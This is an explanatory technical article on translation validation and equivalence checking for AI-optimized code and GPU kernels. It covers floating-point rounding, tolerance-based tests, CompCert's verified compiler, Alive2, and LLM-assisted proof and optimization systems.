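# Translation validation and equivalence checking for AI-optimized code and GPU kernels

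## What it means for rewritten code to compute the same thing

Equivalence checking is the task of deciding whether two programs compute the same thing. Compiler writers have long needed it. A compiler turns source code into machine instructions and rewrites the code many times to make it run faster. A mistake in any rewrite can silently change the results. Translation validation is the form of equivalence checking in which a separate tool compares each output of the compiler with the corresponding input, without assuming that the compiler is correct. Both now have a second use because AI systems have begun to rewrite the low-level code used to train and run AI models.

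One early case is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent in which Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automated evaluators score them, and the better ones become the starting point for further changes. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports a 23% speedup in a matrix-multiplication routine central to Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The speedup came from a better way to divide a large multiplication into small ones. Nobody proved the faster version correct. The engineers took it to be correct by construction because AlphaEvolve could choose only the sizes of the pieces, not the operation performed on them.

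AlphaEvolve edited the compiler's output for FlashAttention, a widely used implementation of the attention step in transformer models, and made it up to 32.5% faster. Edits at that level can change what the code computes, so the team ran each proposed version against the unmodified code on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), a post on the company's engineering blog, describes an agent that searches through hundreds of alternative versions of a routine and keeps the fastest correct one. The agent raised training throughput by over 25% for an advertising model on Meta's own MTIA chips. Meta has given two accounts of how a version qualifies as correct. The post refers to "bitwise accuracy" against a reference implementation, a slow version that engineers trust. The technical paper, *KernelEvolve*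 (2025), describes a comparison that lets the two outputs differ by a small amount, which depends on the precision of the numbers. A routine can easily pass this comparison without being bitwise accurate.

The kind of expert review that FlashAttention received is hard to keep up when AI produces code this quickly. Meta's engineers estimate that optimizing one routine for one type of chip takes two to eight weeks by hand, and their agent does it in hours. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

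### How a GPU runs a kernel

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is fast because it does thousands of small calculations at once. A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU and computes one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. It runs as thousands of parallel threads, each executing the same code on its own share of the data. The threads are grouped into blocks, often of a few hundred. Threads in the same block share a small, fast memory, and the blocks run in no fixed order.

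A kernel can add 1,024 numbers with one block of 256 threads. Each thread adds four of the numbers and writes its subtotal to shared memory. Then 128 threads each add two subtotals, 64 threads add the results in pairs, and so on, until one number is left after eight rounds. A thread must not read a subtotal before another thread has written it, so the programmer puts a barrier between rounds. A barrier is an instruction that makes every thread in the block wait until all the others have reached it.

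A kernel that is missing even one barrier may have a data race, in which two threads access the same memory cell, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing fixes their order. The result then depends on timing, so the sum may be correct a thousand times in a row and wrong on the next run or the next chip. Barriers also slow the kernel down, so any search for speed favors removing them.

Programmers write kernels in languages such as CUDA C++ or Triton. For Nvidia's chips, compilers translate the kernels into PTX, an intermediate instruction language that Nvidia documents publicly. A closed-source Nvidia assembler then turns the PTX into machine code. Anyone who verifies a kernel in PTX still has to trust the assembler to translate it correctly.

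### Equivalence and refinement

Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every permitted input, under a stated definition of "same". For example, if a kernel's author permits only matrix widths that are multiples of 64, a rewrite can behave differently at width 65 and still be equivalent.

Refinement is a one-way relation that is weaker than equivalence and often sufficient. A rewrite refines the original program if it gives only results the original could have given. Suppose the blocks of the original kernel add their subtotals to a running total in whatever order they finish. Because of rounding, one input then has several possible outputs. A rewrite that always adds the subtotals in order of block number refines the original, because it gives one of those outputs every time. Let B(P, x) be the set of results that program P can give on input x. Program Q refines P when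 B(Q, x) ⊆ B(P, x) for every permitted x. Refinement is also the natural relation for languages that leave the behavior in some cases undefined, as C does with division by zero.

A verified compiler, such as CompCert for C, comes with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of every program it compiles. Translation validation checks one output at a time, so it works even when the rewriter is an unverified AI agent. Testing shows only that the original and rewritten code agree on the inputs tested.

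Test inputs are a tiny share of the possible ones. A function of two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a machine testing a billion a second would need about 585 years to try them all. The sample test generator in *KernelEvolve* produces random square matrices in four sizes.

A kernel that passes on its own may also fail when combined with other rewritten kernels. The benchmark *FastKernels* (2026) compares agent-written kernels with the expert-written ones in production software. Some of its tasks are whole modules, which are parts of a model that contain smaller kernels. Agents produced 71 winning kernels at this level. When the smaller kernels inside them were also replaced with agent-written versions, 26 of the 71 (37%) failed the correctness test. Small errors that add up could explain these failures, as could bugs that the separate tests missed.

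### Rounding, and why fast code regroups its sums

Even a check that covers every input has to say what "same output" means, because computers do not calculate with real numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. After each operation the hardware rounds the result to the nearest number that fits the format. Near 100,000,000 those numbers lie 8 apart. Hence, in 32-bit arithmetic:

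(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Floating-point addition is not associative, so regrouping a sum can change its result. With a = 1, b = 100,000,000 and c = −100,000,000 in single precision, (a + b) + c is 0 because 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000 before c is added, while a + (b + c) is 1 because the large numbers cancel first. Swapping the two numbers in a single addition never changes its result.

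Fast parallel code still has to regroup additions. Adding 1,024 numbers from left to right takes 1,023 additions, and each needs the result of the one before, so extra threads don't help. The kernel with 256 threads groups the numbers differently and finishes in eleven steps, three inside each thread and eight rounds of pairing. A matrix multiplication computes one such sum for each entry of the result, and dividing the work into pieces of a different size can regroup every sum. Such a change, including the one behind AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup, leaves the mathematics the same but can change the last bits of the answer.

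Regrouping need not make the answer worse. Each addition introduces a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, about 6 parts in 100 million. To a first approximation, the error of a whole sum is therefore at most

k × 2⁻²⁴ × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|),

where k is the largest number of additions that any one input passes through. From left to right, k is 1,023. In the parallel kernel it is 11. So a rewrite may disagree with the reference because the rewrite is the more accurate of the two.

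Floating-point arithmetic also has values that the real numbers lack. A result too large for the format (above roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ in 32 bits) becomes an infinity, and an operation with no sensible answer, such as 0/0 or infinity minus infinity, gives a NaN ("not a number"). Infinities and NaNs are called non-finite values. Floating-point arithmetic also has a negative zero, which compares as equal to ordinary zero but differs from it in one bit. Dividing 1 by negative zero gives minus infinity.

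School algebra can fail when values are infinite or negative zero. For example, x − x is NaN when x is infinite, and adding 0 to negative zero gives positive zero. Such failures can affect softmax, the function transformers use to turn scores into proportions. Softmax divides eˣ for each score x by the sum of all those exponentials. Algebraically, subtracting the largest score from every score first doesn't change the result. But in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, e¹⁰⁰ overflows to infinity, so without the subtraction, softmax divides infinity by infinity for a score of 100 and returns NaN. Subtracting first avoids the overflow and gives a sensible proportion.

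### Three meanings of "same"

Since regrouped sums rarely match exactly, testers usually settle for closeness. They accept an output a, against the reference's output b, if every entry satisfies

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol × |b|.

The *allclose* function in PyTorch, the machine-learning library Meta's engineers use, applies this formula. The relative tolerance, rtol, makes the permitted difference grow with the size of the reference value. The absolute tolerance, atol, permits a small difference when the reference value is near zero, where rtol alone would permit almost none. With PyTorch's default settings, rtol = 10⁻⁵ and atol = 10⁻⁸, a reference value of 1,000 permits a difference of about 0.01.

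The formula can reject valid results and accept wrong ones. In the example with 100,000,000, it treats 0 and 1 as a mismatch, although each is the correctly rounded result of a legitimate order of addition. If a tester sets atol to 0.01 and the right answers are all near 0.005, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. Differences can also accumulate across rewrites. If each of ten successive rewrites stays within tolerance of the previous version, the last can differ from the original by about ten times the tolerance.

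People who call two kernels "the same" may mean that they are equal in real arithmetic without rounding, equal within a tolerance, or equal in every bit. These three meanings do not form a single order from weakest to strongest, as a few pairs of programs show.

| Pair of programs, in 32-bit arithmetic | Exact arithmetic | Within a tolerance | Every bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sum from left to right; the same sum in pairs | equal | usually equal | often different |
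| Softmax with and without the subtraction, at a score of 100 | equal | different | different |
| x + ((100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000); x + 0, for finite x | different | equal | equal |

The last pair is contrived, but it shows that two programs can give bit-identical outputs on every finite input and still express different mathematics.

Meta's two accounts of KernelEvolve differ on whether a rewritten kernel's output must match the original's bit for bit or only within a tolerance. Meta probably used tolerances, because a bitwise rule would have rejected many kernels that add numbers in a different order, and much of the speedup comes from that reordering. The paper also mentions tolerances twice, once for the general method and once for a test on 160 standard operations.

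### What a certificate rests on

The trusted base of a certificate is everything that must be correct for the certificate to support its stated claim. For a test, that includes the reference, the choice of inputs, the tolerance and the script that compares the outputs. A proof can cover every permitted input, but a person or program has to find it, and trusting the author provides little assurance if an AI system wrote both the kernel and the proof.

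Logicians met this difficulty long before AI wrote proofs. *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry* (Barendregt, 2007) describes it as a regress in which a complex product needs a tool to verify it, the proofs grow so long that they need a tool as well, and the regress stops only if the last tool is simple. An early answer was Automath, a language for computer-checkable mathematics that the Dutch mathematician N.G. de Bruijn conceived in 1968. *Characteristics of de Bruijn’s early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022) calls it the first theorem prover that actually worked.

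A proof assistant is software, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), in which people or programs write proofs that a machine can check. It satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if a small independent program can check those proofs. Paulson (2022) explains in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that the assistant must therefore store the low-level proof in full. The checker then only has to confirm that each step follows one of a small number of logical rules. It can be short even when the proof runs to megabytes, and a sceptic can write their own. The check fails if any step is wrong, so it does not matter who found the proof or how, even if a language model guessed it.

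Paulson contrasts this with the LCF architecture, named after a proof assistant of the 1970s. In this architecture, only a protected core of the program can create a theorem, and the software discards each proof step once it is done. Discarding the steps saves memory, but a sceptic then has no stored proof to recheck and has to trust the core.

The trusted base can be very small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes one for proof-carrying code, where a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run. The logic, the definition of "safe" and the checker total less than 2,700 lines. Many automatic tools instead rely on an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula about numbers, bits or arrays can be satisfied. Solvers are large, and the whole solver belongs to the trusted base unless it outputs a proof that a small checker can check.

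A proof checker, however small, cannot determine whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Paulson considers this the most important concern. If the definitions or the statement are wrong, the proof means nothing, and the risk is greater for real-world systems than for pure mathematics. For a GPU kernel, the definitions must specify what each instruction does, which inputs are allowed, and whether "same" means equal in exact arithmetic, equal within a tolerance, or identical bit for bit. Two softmax kernels can be correctly proved equal over the real numbers even if one of them returns NaN at a score of 100.

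## CompCert, a compiler proved correct once for all programs

The developers of CompCert, a verified C compiler, proved it correct once, so compiling a new program with it requires no new proof. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) describes an early version that translated Clight, a large subset of C, into assembly code for PowerPC processors, which are popular in avionics. According to CompCert's current manual, the compiler now accepts almost all of C and also produces code for ARM, x86 and RISC-V processors, but not for GPUs.

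### The theorem

The theorem concerns what an observer can see of a running program: whether it terminates, runs forever or "goes wrong", and which inputs and outputs it performs along the way. Going wrong means doing something undefined, such as reading outside an array. Leroy writes S ⇓ B when program S runs with observable behavior B, and Comp(S) = OK(C) when the compiler turns S into the code C without reporting an error. For all S and C, and every B that is not a case of going wrong, the theorem is:

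Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B ⟹ C ⇓ B

If the source program runs without going wrong and the compiler accepts it, the compiled code behaves exactly as the source does. Any property of behavior proved about the source therefore also holds for the compiled code.

This is a case of refinement. If S goes wrong, the theorem does not constrain the compiled code C, so the compiler may delete a division by zero whose result the program never uses. The C language lets a compiler choose the evaluation order of some expressions. Clight fixes that order, so each program has one behavior on a given input and the theorem can take this simple form.

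The theorem rules out silently wrong code. It does not cover running time or memory use, which are not observable behavior, so a very slow compiled program would still satisfy it. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy it.

### How the proof works, on four lines of code

CompCert translates C to assembly in 15 passes, through eight intermediate languages. Each pass has its own proof that it preserves the program's behavior. Passes that each preserve behavior also preserve it when run in sequence, so the 15 proofs combine into a proof for the whole compiler.

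Most of these proofs use a simulation argument. The prover defines a relation between states of the original program and states of the transformed one, then shows that the two starting states are related. The main step is to show that whenever the original takes a step from a related state, the transformed program can take steps with the same input and output that lead to a related state again. By induction, the two programs' states stay related and their input and output match for a run of any length.

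Register allocation, the pass Leroy works through, shows what such a relation looks like. Suppose a program computes (a + b)² − a. By this stage the compiler has split the work into single operations on temporaries, of which it can use as many as it likes:

```
1: s = a + b
2: d = s * s
3: e = d - a
4: return e
```

A processor has only a few registers, so several temporaries have to share one. Let φ be the function that gives each temporary its register. If φ puts a and e in R1, and b, s and d in R2, two registers are enough:

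```
1: R2 = R1 + R2
2: R2 = R2 * R2
3: R1 = R2 - R1
4: return R1
```

Leroy's relation requires a temporary t and its register φ(t) to have the same value only if t is live at the current line, meaning that a later instruction may read t's current value. Requiring this of every temporary would fail after the first line. With a = 3 and b = 4, R2 now holds 7, while b is still 4 in the original. The mismatch does no harm because the program never reads b again.

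Line 1 shows why the relation still holds after a step. Both a and b are live before it, so R1 and R2 hold their values and both programs compute the same sum. The compiled program writes the sum to R2, the register for s. The only other temporary still live is a, and its register is unchanged because φ never gives the same register to two temporaries that are live at the same time. The same argument works for every arithmetic instruction in any program, whatever the values, and similar arguments cover memory accesses, branches and calls.

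The 2009 proof took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq (now Rocq). Of those lines, 14% define the compiler's algorithms and 76% prove them correct.

### Checking an answer instead of proving the method

The example took φ as given, but finding φ is the hard part. The compiler builds a graph with an edge between any two temporaries that need different registers, then colors it so that connected nodes get different colors. Each color represents a register or a slot in memory. Finding a coloring with the fewest colors is NP-hard, so compilers use elaborate heuristics.

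Leroy judged the chosen heuristic difficult to prove correct and did not try. An unverified program does the coloring, and a small checker, proved correct in Coq, examines the result. The checker goes through the edges to confirm that the two ends of each have different colors, and it also confirms that integers and floating-point numbers go to registers of the right type. It does not depend on how the heuristic found its answer. If the check fails, compilation stops.

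A verified compiler can use translation validation by following an unverified pass with a verified checker. Leroy shows that this gives as strong a guarantee as a verified pass, because any output the checker accepts is correct. However, the checker may reject correct outputs that it can't confirm. Leroy describes the same arrangement for instruction scheduling, which reorders instructions to keep the processor busy. CompCert 2.0, released in 2013, introduced a new register allocator that the project's release notes describe as based on validation after the fact.

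### What random testing found

The best independent evidence about CompCert comes from *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), which compared it with ordinary compilers. The researchers built Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result under the C standard. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the printed checksums. If two checksums differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

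Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Most of these made the compiler crash, but 29 of the GCC bugs and 66 of the LLVM bugs made it produce wrong code. At least 49 of all the GCC bugs and 75 of all the LLVM bugs were in the middle end, the part of a compiler that does most of the optimizing.

The testers found six bugs in CompCert's unverified front end that silently produced wrong code. One of them made the compiled program evaluate −1 ≤ 1 as false. Two more bugs arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted an instruction's 16-bit limit on a number. CompCert generated a number that didn't fit, and the assembler caught the mistake. CompCert also crashed on a handful of programs.

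Testing with Csmith found no middle-end bugs in CompCert. By early 2011 CompCert's developers had fixed the front end, partly by extending the proof to cover more of it. Six CPU-years of testing found no wrong-code errors in the development version, which was the only compiler tested for which this was true. Csmith did not generate floating-point code, so the result is evidence about integers, pointers and control flow.

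### Speed, use and what remains to be trusted

In 2009, code compiled by CompCert ran on average 7% slower than GCC's at GCC's first optimization level and 12% slower than at its second, on a small set of test programs. According to the current manual, CompCert's code runs at about 90% of the speed of GCC 11's at the first level on 64-bit ARM processors. Matrix code does worse because CompCert still has no loop optimizations. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (2021) gives an example from a matrix kernel whose innermost loop adds a product to the entry C[i][j]. CompCert's code computed the address of C[i][j] twice in every iteration, although the address stays the same throughout the loop. The paper presents a verified pass that moves such repeated work out of the loop.

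For aircraft software, the guarantee can matter more than the lost speed. In March 2026, CompCert was part of the certification of a flight computer for the ATR 42 and 72, two regional airliners. According to the CompCert project, this was the first time that the use of a compiler counted toward the certification of critical avionics software.

About 90% of the compiler's algorithms now have proofs, including all the optimizations and, since 2014, the parser. The trusted base still includes the preprocessor, some early simplifications of the source code, the assembler, the linker, Coq, and the tools that turn the Coq code into an executable program. Leroy worried least about Coq, whose small proof checker rechecks every finished proof, and considered the formal descriptions of C and of the processor the most delicate part. The PowerPC bugs support that judgment, because the proof was sound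 but the processor it described was slightly different from the real one.

### Floating point in source order

The 2009 version of CompCert had no full formal account of rounding. In *Verified compilation of floating-point computations* (2015), Boldo, Jourdan and colleagues used Coq to formalize IEEE 754, the standard that defines floating-point formats and rounding, and extended CompCert's proof to cover it. This made CompCert the first compiler proved to preserve the meaning of floating-point programs.

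Preserving the meaning here means performing the same operations in the same order, with the same rounding after each, so CompCert guarantees bitwise equality with what the source program specifies. Only NaN needs special treatment, because the standard doesn't fully determine its bits and processors differ. CompCert's *Module Floats* therefore defines those bits separately for each type of processor.

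Such a strict rule excludes most of the optimizations that make numerical code fast. *Icing*, by Becker, Darulova and colleagues, lists rewrites that a verified compiler of this type cannot make, including regrouping a sum and replacing x − x with 0. Another is replacing a separate multiplication and addition with a fused multiply-add, a single instruction that computes a × b + c and rounds once instead of twice. If a = b = 1 + 2⁻¹² and c = −(1 + 2⁻¹¹) in 32-bit arithmetic, the separate operations give 0 because the first rounding discards the last digit of the product. CompCert has to preserve that result, even though the fused instruction gives the exact answer, 2⁻²⁴.

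A programmer can still regroup the sum by hand, and CompCert will preserve that version. CompCert can't do the regrouping itself, though fast GPU kernels depend on it.

A theorem can allow such rewrites if it guarantees less. *Verified Compilation and Optimization of Floating-Point Programs in CakeML* (Becker, Rabe and colleagues, 2022) presents RealCake, an extension of CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of ML. The programmer states the range of the inputs and the largest acceptable error. RealCake then regroups and fuses operations, and proves that the machine code's result lies within that error of the result the original program would give in exact arithmetic. For a jet engine controller with two inputs, the proved bound is 2⁻⁵. Because the error is measured from the exact result, a rewrite is not penalized for rounding less than the original.

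RealCake can bound the error only for code without loops or branches, so it cannot handle a matrix multiplication, which consists of loops. On 51 small benchmark programs, its floating-point rewrites increased speed by only 3% on average and 16% at most. Progress on mainstream compilers has also been slow. *Towards Verified Compilation of Floating-point Optimization in Scientific Computing Programs* (Tekriwal and Sarracino, 2025) proves in Rocq that fusing one expression, a × b + c, in LLVM's intermediate language changes the result by no more than a stated rounding bound. The proof covers only 64-bit numbers and assumes that no infinity or NaN arises.

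### Why the theorem does not carry over to an AI rewriter

CompCert's theorem is about one function, Comp, which Leroy wrote in Coq's own programming language, so the proof can go through its code case by case. A proof can't go through a language model this way, because the model's output depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody can look at those numbers and find a rule that every output follows.

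Freezing the model and removing the randomness from its sampling would make it a fixed function. But a theorem that all its outputs are correct would almost certainly be false, because language models do write wrong kernels and a single one would refute it. A proof about one model would also not apply to its successor.

CompCert's proof makes no assumption about where a graph coloring comes from, so a language model could replace the coloring heuristic and the guarantee would still hold. But the coloring check is simple because the untrusted program only chooses a register or memory slot for each temporary. If an AI system may rewrite a whole kernel, the checker has to determine whether the old and new programs are equivalent. No algorithm can do this for all programs, so any checker for such a system will have to reject some correct kernels.

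The alternative is to give the AI less freedom. *A Verified Approach to High-Performance Tensor-Program Optimization* (Liu, 2026) builds fast code from rewrites that each have a proof. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, and Liu's language, ATL, expresses computations on tensors as algebraic formulas. The programmer speeds up a formula by applying theorems, each stating that two formulas are equal. An image blur, for instance, can finish one stage for the whole picture before starting the next, or work through the picture tile by tile, and a chain of proved rewrites turns one version into the other. A verified translator then turns the final formula into loops over arrays.

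The thesis also covers CuTe and sparse tensors, which both matter for AI workloads. CuTe is the notation Nvidia's programmers use to describe how a tensor's entries are laid out in GPU memory. Liu formalizes it and proves that operations such as combining two layouts are correct. Sparse tensors consist mostly of zeros, and programs store them in compressed form. Liu uses rewrites that are proved correct to turn a program for full tensors into one that works on the compressed data. Liu compares the speed of the resulting code with that of Halide, an established system for image processing, and TACO, one for sparse tensors.

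Programmers choose which of Liu's rewrites to apply, but an AI agent could choose instead. A bad choice could make the program slower but not incorrect. AlphaEvolve's search over the sizes of matrix pieces worked similarly, but without the proofs. The agent could use only the rewrites in the catalogue, and each new one would need its own theorem first. It could not have made AlphaEvolve's edits to the compiled code of FlashAttention. Because of rounding, the theorem for a rewrite that regroups a sum would also need an error bound before it held for the floating-point numbers a GPU uses.

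## Alive2 and the checking of each optimization separately

Most software depends on compilers far larger than CompCert. In *Alive2*, Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) judged it impractical to prove LLVM correct because it had about 2.6 million lines of C++. Their tool, Alive2, instead takes one function before and after an optimization and tries to prove the change correct for every input. Researchers now also use it on code rewritten by AI.

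### Where the idea came from

Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman named the approach in their 1998 paper *Translation Validation*. They worked on compilers that turn Signal, a language for control systems, into C, and proposed checking each compilation after it finished. The approach goes back further, to Hanan Samet's 1975 Stanford thesis on automatically proving translations correct. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025) cites both works.

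In 2000 George Necula built a translation validator for GCC that compared the program before and after each optimization pass, without help from the compiler. It checked GCC's compilation of itself and the Linux kernel. Building it took about as much effort as writing one compiler pass.

A validator can have bugs too, so in 2008 Jean-Baptiste Tristan and Xavier Leroy proved in Coq that two validators for instruction scheduling accept only correct results. CompCert's checked passes rest on the same kind of proof. But each of these validators handles one type of optimization, and Lopes and colleagues note that general validators are harder to verify. Nobody has verified Alive2. Its trusted base includes Z3, a large SMT solver, and its own 23,000 lines of C++. While developing Alive2, the team found six bugs that could make Z3 give wrong answers.

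### From two functions to one formula

LLVM translates a program into its intermediate representation (IR), a low-level language, and its optimizer then rewrites the IR. Alive2 compares two versions of an IR function, the source (before optimization) and the target (after). It checks refinement rather than equivalence because LLVM's optimizer often exploits undefined behavior.

Undefined behavior in LLVM has a severe form and a milder one. A program that triggers the severe form, for example by dividing by zero, may do anything. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr replace x / y with code that returns 8888 when y is zero and x / y otherwise. This is a legal refinement, but the reverse is not, because it would replace a definite answer with undefined behavior. The milder form is poison, an invalid value that spreads through later arithmetic. If the source returns poison, the target may return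 any value, but it must not trigger severe undefined behavior.

Suppose an optimizer replaces (x × 2) / 2 with x, where x is a signed 32-bit integer. Such integers run from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1. LLVM's ordinary multiplication wraps around, so a product that is too large reappears at the negative end of the range. Alive2 asks the solver for a counterexample, an x for which

wrap(2x) / 2 ≠ x.

One counterexample is x = 2³⁰. Doubling it gives 2³¹, which is one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer and wraps to −2³¹. Halving that gives −2³⁰, but the target returns 2³⁰, so the rewrite is wrong.

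LLVM can also mark a multiplication "nsw", for "no signed wrap", which makes its result poison if it overflows. Compilers usually add this mark when translating C because C leaves signed overflow undefined. Alive2 stores a value and a poison flag for every variable, so it can now restrict the search to inputs for which the source is not poison:

−2³¹ ≤ 2x ≤ 2³¹ − 1 and wrap(2x) / 2 ≠ x.

No x satisfies both conditions, because the arithmetic doesn't wrap in that range. The solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, which proves the rewrite correct for all 2³² inputs. At x = 2³⁰ the source returns poison, so the target may return 2³⁰.

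The solver turns the arithmetic into a circuit of true-or-false operations and analyzes the circuit, ruling out many inputs at a time instead of trying them one by one. For larger functions, Alive2 splits the question into several queries. These check, for example, that the target has undefined behavior only where the source does, that the returned values match, and that the target leaves memory in a permitted state.

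### Loops, timeouts and function boundaries

Alive2 handles a loop by copying its body a set number of times. It does not check executions that need more iterations, so it misses bugs that appear only in later ones. Vectorization, which makes one instruction process several array entries at once, may merge 32 iterations of a loop into one. The source loop then needs at least 64 copies of its body for the check to cover two iterations of the new loop.

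To see how much Alive2 misses, Lopes and colleagues ran it on 36 known LLVM bugs, picked at random from other people's reports. It caught 29. Five of the misses came from a simplification in how it models memory, one from an infinite loop, and one from a loop that needed about 65,000 iterations.

Alive2 also works on one function at a time, so it cannot validate inlining, in which a compiler copies the body of one function into another. Many queries are also too hard for the solver. The team compiled five programs, including gzip and the database SQLite, and collected about 24,000 cases in which LLVM had changed a function. Alive2 proved 22% of them correct and timed out on another 22%. More than half used features it did not support at the time. Raising the time limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5%.

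Some of these limits come from the solver, and a proof assistant can avoid them if someone writes the proofs. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu et al., 2026) presents Trivet, a system that uses a language model to write them. Trivet states the refinement theorem in Lean, proves the routine cases itself and leaves gaps for the model to fill. The model looks for a counterexample at the same time. Lean checks the proof or counterexample, and Trivet confirms that the model has not altered the theorem or added axioms.

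Trivet proved all 74 valid rewrites in its test set and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. One rewrite replaces the unsigned integer comparison (x / y) × y ≤ x with "true". Trivet proved the 32-bit version in under six minutes, while Alive2 failed to prove it in two hours. Alive2 was faster on easy cases, needing less than a second for each of 15 rewrites that took Trivet a median of almost eight minutes.

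Lean can also prove a loop correct by induction, for any number of iterations. In one test case, the source computes a quotient by repeated subtraction and the target uses a single division. The model had to find a loop invariant, a statement that stays true in every iteration, and it produced "the subtractions done so far plus those still to come equal the final quotient". So far Trivet handles only simple loops that the target eliminates entirely, and it covers integers but not memory or floating point.

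### Floating point and "fast-math" flags

Alive2 translates floating-point operations into the solver's own theory of IEEE 754 arithmetic. The target must return exactly the value the source would, including the sign of a zero, with no tolerance. As in CompCert, the exception is NaN, whose bits Alive2 leaves unspecified. This precision takes a lot of computation, and Lopes and Regehr list floating-point operations among the common causes of timeouts.

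Programmers who want faster code can relax floating-point rules with "fast-math" options, which LLVM records as flags on individual instructions. The flag "nsz" (no signed zeros) means that a result of zero may be either +0 or −0. Alive2 models this as a free choice, which exposed a bug in LLVM. LLVM had simplified a × b + 0 to a × b when only the multiplication had the flag. The original code never returns −0, because adding +0 turns −0 into +0, but the simplified code can.

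The most important flag for kernels is "reassoc", which lets the compiler regroup operations. Under the definition of refinement, a regrouped sum is correct if it equals the rounded result of some grouping of the original. Ten numbers can be added in 34,459,425 ways, even counting a + b and b + a as the same. A matrix multiplication may add thousands of products for each entry, so no checker could go through the groupings one at a time. The checkers built for GPU kernels instead treat numbers as exact or bound the rounding error.

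Regrouping can fail for integers too. For 8-bit additions marked "nsw", LLVM turned a + b + c + d into (a + c) + (b + d). With a = c = 100 and b = d = −100, the running total in the source stays within the range −128 to 127. In the target, a + c is 200, which overflows and becomes poison. LLVM's developers fixed the bug by dropping the mark from the new additions.

### Bugs in LLVM and its ARM backend

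Both of these bugs turned up when Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's test suite. LLVM was passing every test, but the tests are coarse. For example, a test of a rule that turns division into a shift may only look for a shift instruction in the output, whereas Alive2 checks what the output computes. Alive2 flagged 121 violations, 15 of which were its own errors or tests designed to fail. The team reported 47 bugs to LLVM's developers, who had fixed 28 of them by the time the paper appeared, partly with the team's patches.

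Some violations arose because LLVM's developers disagreed about what their language meant. For example, the manual was vague about how "select", an instruction that chooses between two values, treats poison. It had at least five possible readings, and different parts of the compiler followed different ones. The team had to get the community to agree on a meaning before anyone could say which optimizations were wrong, and it contributed to eight changes to the manual. Alive2 has since become a common tool in LLVM's development, and more than 900 issues in LLVM's bug tracker link to Alive2's online version.

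Alive2 checks only LLVM's intermediate language. It doesn't cover the backend, which turns that language into machine instructions and consists of about a million lines of C++, with optimizations of its own. Berger and colleagues built arm-tv to check the backend for 64-bit ARM processors. The tool translates the ARM code back into LLVM's language, uses LLVM to simplify the result, and then uses Alive2 to check that it refines the original function. The check therefore relies on the correctness of the optimizer that Alive2 was built to check. The team accepted this because its attempt to write its own simplifier had gone badly.

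arm-tv has exposed 45 cases in which LLVM's ARM backend produced wrong code, mostly in tests on randomly generated or mutated programs. Developers have fixed 39 of them. In one case, a program replaced a single byte in a 16-byte vector, at a position given by a variable. If the position was 16 or more, LLVM's rules made the result poison, but the ARM code wrote to memory outside the vector. An attacker who controlled the position might have been able to exploit this. Ordinary testing would probably have missed the bug, since someone would have had to notice the damaged memory and trace it back to the compiler.

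On SPEC CPU 2017, a standard set of realistic programs, arm-tv found no wrong code, but 40% of its checks timed out after ten minutes, compared with 3.1% for LLVM's small test functions. The tool does not support GPUs because Alive2 cannot yet handle their separate memories, and the team has no plans to make it analyze more than one thread at a time.

### Checking AI rewrites with Alive2

Alive2 can check a language model's rewrite of a function in LLVM's intermediate language just as it checks any other rewrite. The compiler keeps the original if the check fails or times out, so the model need not be trusted. The check also catches errors that testing misses. In *LLM-Vectorizer* (2024), a language model vectorized 149 benchmark programs, and 125 of the results passed a test that compared checksums of the outputs. Alive2 then proved 37 of those 125 wrong.

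Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VeriOpt*, used Alive2 during training as well. They trained a small model with 3 billion parameters to do the work of "instcombine", the LLVM pass that makes thousands of small local simplifications. In the first stages, each attempt earned the reward

t × (1 + a × (1 + m)) + b.

Here t is 1 if the answer has the requested format, a is 1 if Alive2 proves it correct, and m is 1 if it matches LLVM's answer exactly. The term b, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the text is to LLVM's answer. A proved rewrite therefore scores at least 2 and a wrong one less than 2, though a nearly right answer still gets some reward. The model also learned to predict Alive2's error messages. In the last stage, the reward depended on estimated speed and was zero unless Alive2 proved the rewrite correct.

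Alive2 verified 89.9% of the trained model's outputs on 4,386 test functions, and only 1.5% of all outputs were unchanged copies of the input. Before training, 73.2% of the model's outputs were correct, but most of those were copies. Only 16.4% of all outputs were both correct and different from the input. The trained model's code was an estimated 2.3 times as fast as unoptimized code, compared with 2.39 times for LLVM's pass, and it beat LLVM's version on a fifth of the functions. The speed estimate is a simple one that adds up the estimated time for each instruction.

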